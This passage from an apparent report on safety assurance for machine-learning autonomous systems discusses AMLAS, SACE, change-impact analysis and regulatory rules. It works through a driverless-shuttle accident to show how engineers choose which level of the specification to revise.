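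### The feedback loops in AMLAS and SACE

Researchers at the University of York have written one guide to safety cases for machine-learning components and another for whole autonomous systems. The first, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divides the work on a component into six stages: defining its role in the system, writing its safety requirements, assembling the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. A loop marked "Feedback and Iterate" connects all six. If verification shows that the model breaks a requirement in some conditions, developers may have to retrain it, return to the data or even reconsider the requirement, "depending upon the nature of the findings".

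The guidance doesn't explain which findings lead to which stage. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe one possible route, in which developers analyse the conditions where the model broke a requirement, decide whether to change its robustness requirements, and then collect more data.

AMLAS goes no higher than the component, roughly levels 5 and 6 of the specification. It assumes that the safety requirements from the system's designers are correct, and leaves the evidence for this to the system's safety case. A team that relied on AMLAS alone could repeat the process many times without finding a missing scenario. The guidance does require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, including tests of the whole system in a set of operational scenarios. But if none of those scenarios includes a person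 lying on the ground, the updated system can pass every test and still run over someone in that position.

The companion guide, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers most of the higher levels, from the operating conditions and hazardous scenarios down to the requirements on each subsystem. If design work reveals a hazard that developers had missed, they must update the hazard identification and then revisit later stages such as the safety requirements. This rule is clearer than the one in AMLAS because a missed hazard obviously belongs to hazard identification, while a collision on the road is harder to trace to a particular stage. SACE covers only the work before deployment, and it takes the definition of acceptable risk as given.

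SACE does help to explain how gaps in the scenario list arise. In one of its examples, the developers of a shuttle bus for a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately, because a general entry for "people" could hide differences that affect safety. In another, an office robot's laser scanner may not detect a translucent wall. But developers can't record every distinction. If they described people by two age groups, four postures, three kinds of clothing and five kinds of load, they would have 120 types of person, or 3,600 combinations with 30 types of location. Whenever they leave a distinction out, they are assuming that it doesn't matter.

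### Standards and change-impact analysis

The standards for vehicles in service leave a similar choice open. When monitoring reveals a new hazard, developers who follow ISO 21448 decide for themselves how much of the design to change. Under UL 4600, a breached safety performance indicator points to one claim in the safety case. But the cause of a false claim may lie anywhere in the argument beneath it, and a failure that no indicator measures points to no claim.

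Change-impact analysis is an older method for working out what a change affects. Developers record which scenarios they derived from each hazard, which requirements from each scenario, and which tests check each requirement. When they change one item, they follow the links to everything that depends on it. For example, a hazard might have six scenarios, each with four requirements, and each requirement might have ten tests. A change to one requirement affects ten tests. A change to one scenario affects four requirements and 40 tests, and a change to the hazard affects six scenarios, 24 requirements and 240 tests.

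IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires this kind of analysis. If a change affects safety, developers must return to an appropriate phase of development and repeat the phases that follow. Boeing's engineers did not repeat their failure analysis after redesigning MCAS, which is the kind of omission the method is meant to prevent. But the standard leaves developers to judge which phase is appropriate.

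Machine learning weakens the method in two ways. Retraining can alter a model's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the repair, so developers can't use the links to decide which tests of the model to skip. The links also start from written items, so if nobody wrote down the assumption that people stand upright, engineers can't use them to trace its consequences. They then have to go through each document and ask whether they would have written it differently had they known the assumption was false.

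### Argyris and Dietterich on deeper revision

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning helps to explain why engineers may stop too early. *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977) compares single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit but can't check whether 68 is the right setting. In double-loop learning, people also question the goal or assumption that governs their action.

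In Argyris's terms, adding pictures of a missed pedestrian to the training set is single-loop learning, while asking why nobody had requested such pictures, and what else the same oversight affected, is double-loop learning. Argyris wrote about managers, and his distinction gives engineers no rule for when to stop asking. Not every error needs double-loop learning. A typing mistake in an otherwise sound program may need only a correction and a test.

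Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, argues in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) that revision should be a permanent part of engineering. The paper describes engineered systems as "robust yet fragile". Designers protect them against known hazards, but cutting cost and weight tends to leave a design with little margin. For example, a sensor that can only just detect a standing adult in time has no spare range for detecting someone on the ground.

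Dietterich treats the original design as one path through a space of possible designs. He proposes that engineers keep the design process "on standby" so that they can resume it from an earlier point when they discover a new hazard. A company would have to preserve its requirements, simulations and reasons for rejecting alternatives, and keep people who understand them. Repairs would range from retraining a component to redesigning the whole system. Dietterich suggests that software could diagnose failures with a causal model of the system and perhaps make small repairs, such as marking a newly discovered hazard for the route planner. The proposal is a research outline and has not been tested.

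Continual redesign also conflicts with how authorities approve systems. As Rueß and Burton point out, current certification requires a correct and complete specification before operation begins, which nobody can supply for an open environment. Constant revision also limits the statistical evidence for each version. A company that redesigned its software every week might correct many assumptions but never collect enough test miles to show that any version was safe.

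### A procedure for choosing the level

None of these methods has a rule for choosing which level to start at. The following procedure combines them and adds one. Some of its steps are established practice, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Find the highest level that was wrong or silent. Beginning at the top, ask whether the failure could still have happened if everything below had satisfied this level exactly as written. Reopen the first level for which the answer is yes. This rule is new, although it builds on Rueß and Burton's distinction between problems that come from the task and problems that come from the learning technique.
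2. Revise that level, and write down the false assumption in one sentence. Revising a faulty requirement is ordinary engineering, but developers don't always record the assumption.
3. Derive again everything that depended on the revised part. IEC 61508 and SACE both require this in some form.
4. Search for other hazards that share the assumption. Accident investigators commonly do this, and CAST extends the search to managers and regulators. The feedback loops in AMLAS and SACE don't make it a separate step.
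5. Decide which old evidence still holds. Change-impact analysis covers this for conventional software. For learned components, methods of carrying evidence across a change are still a subject of research.

The rule for choosing the level can also be written with sets. Let P₁ be the set of behaviours that level 1 permits, P₂ the set that level 2 permits, and so on down to P₆, the behaviours of the trained system. If engineers derived each level correctly from the one above, then

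P₆ ⊆ P₅ ⊆ P₄ ⊆ P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

The failure happened, so it belongs to P₆. Engineers look for the highest level whose set also contains it. If the failure belongs to P₃ but not to P₂, they left something out when they derived the scenarios from the hazards. Levels 1 and 2 already exclude the failure, so they can stay unchanged. Unlike Argyris's distinction, this rule gives engineers a point at which to stop asking "why?".

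Level 1 needs slightly different treatment because it sets a tolerable rate of harm, which a single accident rarely refutes. Engineers have to ask whether, given how often the situation occurs, the behaviour that caused the accident would fit within the tolerated risk.

### A driverless shuttle and a worker on the ground

Suppose a driverless shuttle runs through a town centre at 12 miles per hour. A road worker is lying in its lane to look into a drain. The shuttle detects a low object, doesn't recognise it as a person, and drives over the worker's legs. Its software has a rule to ignore unrecognised objects under 30 centimetres high, because cardboard and plastic sheeting had caused needless stops.

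The company accepts at most one serious injury per 10 million kilometres. Its recordings suggest that a shuttle meets someone lying in its lane about once per 2 million kilometres. If it hits all of them, this situation alone causes five times the accepted rate of injuries. A shuttle that satisfied level 1 could not hit people this often, so level 1 does not need to be reopened. Level 2 does not need to be reopened either, because the safety goal is to avoid hitting anyone in the shuttle's path, whatever their posture.

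The scenario list at level 3 includes people who stand, walk and run, based on the false assumption that people in the road are upright. A shuttle could handle every one of those scenarios perfectly and still hit the worker, so engineers reopen the specification at this level.

| Level | Before the accident | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 3. ODD and scenarios | People stand, walk or run | People may also lie, sit, kneel or crawl, at roadworks or anywhere else |
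| 4. Required system behaviour | Ignore unrecognised objects below 30 centimetres | Stop unless the object is clearly harmless; drive more slowly |
| 5. Requirements on the model and its data | Recognise upright people; training images to match | Recognise people in any posture; new images and labelling instructions |
| 6. Trained model and test evidence | Tested on upright people | Retrained and tested on all postures |

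Retraining alone would not have been enough, even if it had worked perfectly. Suppose the shuttle's sensors can distinguish a person on the ground from flat debris only within 8 metres. The shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers. Its stopping distance at speed v is

0.5v + v² / (2 × 2)

At 12 miles per hour, or 5.4 metres per second, the shuttle needs about 9.9 metres to stop, so it would hit a person it recognised at 8 metres. At 10 miles per hour, it stops in about 7.2 metres. The revised scenario list therefore requires a lower speed or better sensors, and adding training images could not reveal that need.

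Other parts of the design may depend on the old assumption less visibly. AMLAS gives an example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80 per cent of video frames and decides by majority over several frames. With five independent frames, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. But if the detector recognises a person on the ground in only 20 per cent of frames, the majority recognises that person about 6 per cent of the time. Voting makes errors more likely when the detector is wrong in most frames.

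Engineers next look beyond the pedestrian detector. The sensor on the shuttle's doors may be at hip height and miss a passenger who has fallen in the doorway. A camera that checks whether passengers have sat down may not detect one who has collapsed on the floor. Remote staff may have trained only with pictures of people standing. None of these faults contributed to the accident, and engineers who began their search with the failed image would probably miss them all.

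The last step is to sort the old evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish a "rebutting defeater", which is a reason to think a claim is false, from an "undercutting defeater", which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. The accident rebuts the claim that the shuttle avoids people, and it also undercuts the company's record of 400,000 kilometres without hitting anyone as evidence for that claim. The record is still accurate, but at one encounter per 2 million kilometres, there is an 82 per cent chance that the shuttles never met anyone lying in their lane in those 400,000 kilometres.

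| Old evidence | What engineers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Braking tests | Keep them, since braking doesn't depend on a person's posture |
| Test images of upright people | Keep the images, but run the retrained model on them again |
| 400,000 kilometres without hitting anyone | Count it as evidence about upright people and the old software only |
| Comparison of the simulator with real driving | Repeat it with people on the ground, because every simulated person stood |

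New tests then have to show that the repair is good enough. If the company allots 5 per cent of its accepted risk to this situation, the shuttle may injure at most one person on the ground per 200 million kilometres. It encounters such a person once per 2 million kilometres, so it may hit at most one in 100. By the rule of three, engineers need about 300 test-track encounters with dummies, all without a collision, to support that limit at 95 per cent confidence. They can run these tests in weeks, but the results support the limit only if the dummies, postures and lighting vary as much as people and conditions do in the street.

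### The same accident with one fact changed

Suppose that, instead of lying ahead of the moving shuttle, the worker had crawled under it at a stop to pick up a tool, and it set off. The safety goals at level 2 were not to hit a person in the shuttle's path and not to close the doors on a passenger. A shuttle could meet both goals and still injure him, so level 2 did not cover this danger and engineers have to reopen it.

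The new safety goal might be never to set off while someone is under or against the shuttle. From this goal, engineers derive scenarios such as a child reaching for a ball or a passenger who has slipped between the shuttle and the kerb. The shuttle probably needs new sensors, because the existing ones don't cover the space beneath the floor. A similar failure occurred in October 2023, when a Cruise car moved off with a woman underneath it.

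How far back engineers reopen the specification depends on how the company worded its safety goals. If the level 2 goal had been that the shuttle must never injure anyone by moving, it would have covered both accidents, and engineers would have reopened only level 3 in each case. A broad goal is less likely to need reopening but gives less help to the people who derive scenarios from it. A company could write its goals so vaguely that level 2 never needed reopening. Reviewers can guard against this by asking which scenarios the company had derived from a goal. If it had derived none for stationary shuttles, they should treat the goal as not covering that case.

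### When an update needs a new approval

Once engineers have chosen a level, the law determines whether they need permission before they release the repair. European and American laws use different tests, but none of the tests depends on how far back the engineers went.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change made after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

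A repair after an unforeseen failure is almost always unplanned, so whether it requires a new assessment depends on whether it affects compliance. A provider that retrains a model to meet its existing requirements can argue that it does not. This is harder to argue for a provider that adds a hazard to its risk analysis and changes the system's required behaviour, because the Act also regulates how providers manage risk. The wording is somewhat unclear on whether a change that only improves compliance "affects" it. If it does not, companies could make deep repairs without a new assessment, but they may well choose shallow repairs to avoid the risk of needing one.

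In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, the law has exempted changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assess the benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

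A plan of this kind suits the types of failure the manufacturer expected. Suppose a sepsis program's plan allows retraining on each hospital's recent patients, as long as the new version detects at least as many cases. If accuracy falls because a hospital has started to treat older patients, the manufacturer can retrain the program and release it without another submission. If the cause is a poor definition of sepsis, retraining with the same definition is still the quickest repair to authorise, but it won't help. Changing what the program predicts would probably fall outside the plan.

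California's rules for driverless services depend on a list. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an amended permit for seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction on operating conditions
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

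A software update is not on the list unless it leads to one of these changes. If the shuttle company wanted to start service at seven in the morning instead of eight, it would have to apply for an amendment, submit an updated safety case and wait for approval. It could replace the model that recognises people without taking any of these steps. The DMV can still ask questions after an incident or restrict the service, but the permit rules do not require anyone outside the company to review the repair before its release. This lets a company correct a dangerous fault quickly, but it also lets the company release a repair that is hasty or made at the wrong level.

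It might be better to let a company release an urgent repair at once if it also reduced the risk in some simple way, such as by lowering the system's speed. The company would then have a fixed time to tell the authority which level of the specification it had reopened and which evidence it had discarded. The authority could require full approval only for changes to levels 1 and 2, which define what the public is asked to tolerate and which harms the company has promised to prevent.

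### Hindsight, cost and the temptation to stop early

After an accident, the false assumption looks obvious, and critics can always blame a higher-level decision, such as the shuttle company's choice of a town centre. The procedure limits hindsight bias by judging each level on documents written before the accident. If the safety goal already prohibited hitting a person, the accident is no reason to rewrite it.

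Hindsight can still distort how engineers describe the assumption. "Road workers don't lie down near drains" is too narrow to reveal other dangers, while "people behave predictably" is so broad that engineers would have to reopen nearly the whole specification. They can test a description by checking the failures it predicts. If the assumption was that people are upright, the shuttle should also have trouble with people who sit, kneel or crawl, which a few days of simulation could check. If it misses only people lying flat, the narrower description is better.

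The amount of work involved is a reasonable objection to going back too far. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that AMLAS requires for a single machine-learning component, and a revised scenario may affect many of them. But the service need not stop throughout the revision. The shuttle company could lower the speed to 10 miles per hour and make the shuttle stop for every low object until a staff member has checked it. Harmless objects such as cardboard boxes would often delay passengers, but the company could keep the shuttle running while its engineers revised levels 3 to 6. If engineers know too little about the failure to choose such a measure, they have a stronger case for stopping the service.

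Companies have reasons to choose the shallowest level. Retraining is cheap and quick, the law may not require a review of it, and it does not imply that managers approved a bad hazard list. Cruise's recall, for example, covered only the last of the car's mistakes. Argyris described a similar reluctance at a large company, where at least five people knew that a product was failing six years before top management gave it up. The losses exceeded 100 million dollars. Employees may likewise know that a scenario list is poor and have no safe way to say so.

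An authority can make it harder for a company to defend reopening too little of the specification by asking for an answer at each level, starting from the top, with the original documents attached. It can also ask the company to predict how often similar events will happen after the repair. An engineer who did not work on the original design is better placed to choose the level than the person who wrote the scenario list. A company could still withhold documents, but in California a false answer would give the authority a separate ground for action.

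There is little evidence that deeper revision prevents recurrence, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Retraining can help. Dietterich reports results from AdvSim, a program by Wang and colleagues that alters the movements of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make a driving system fail. The altered scenes raised collisions nearly fivefold. Retraining on them reduced the collision rate, but the system still collided in 17.7 per cent of cases. The experiment did not test revised requirements, so it can't show whether revising them would have worked better.

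Real cases don't settle the question either. Waymo's June repair apparently went beyond retraining, and the failures still recurred. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's software, procedures and pilot training together, so even a perfect record afterwards could not show which change mattered. Companies also tend to investigate their worst failures most deeply, and those may be more likely to recur whatever anyone does.

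A fair comparison of shallow and deep repairs would need many cases. Suppose the same kind of failure returns after 40 per cent of shallow repairs and 20 per cent of deep ones. Researchers would need about 80 repairs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The public record contains far fewer with a known cause and outcome.

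The argument for going deeper therefore depends mainly on logic. If a false assumption stays in place, engineers have no reason to expect the next design decision based on it to be right. The safety gained by correcting it depends on how many hazards share it. In the earlier example of a fleet with 100,000 equally rare hazards, repairing one lowered the failure rate by 0.001 per cent. Correcting an assumption behind 200 of them would still lower it by only 0.2 per cent. If an assumption lay behind half of a fleet's failures, correcting it would halve the rate. Authorities could find out which situation is more common by recording, for every recall, which level the company reopened and whether similar events happened again.
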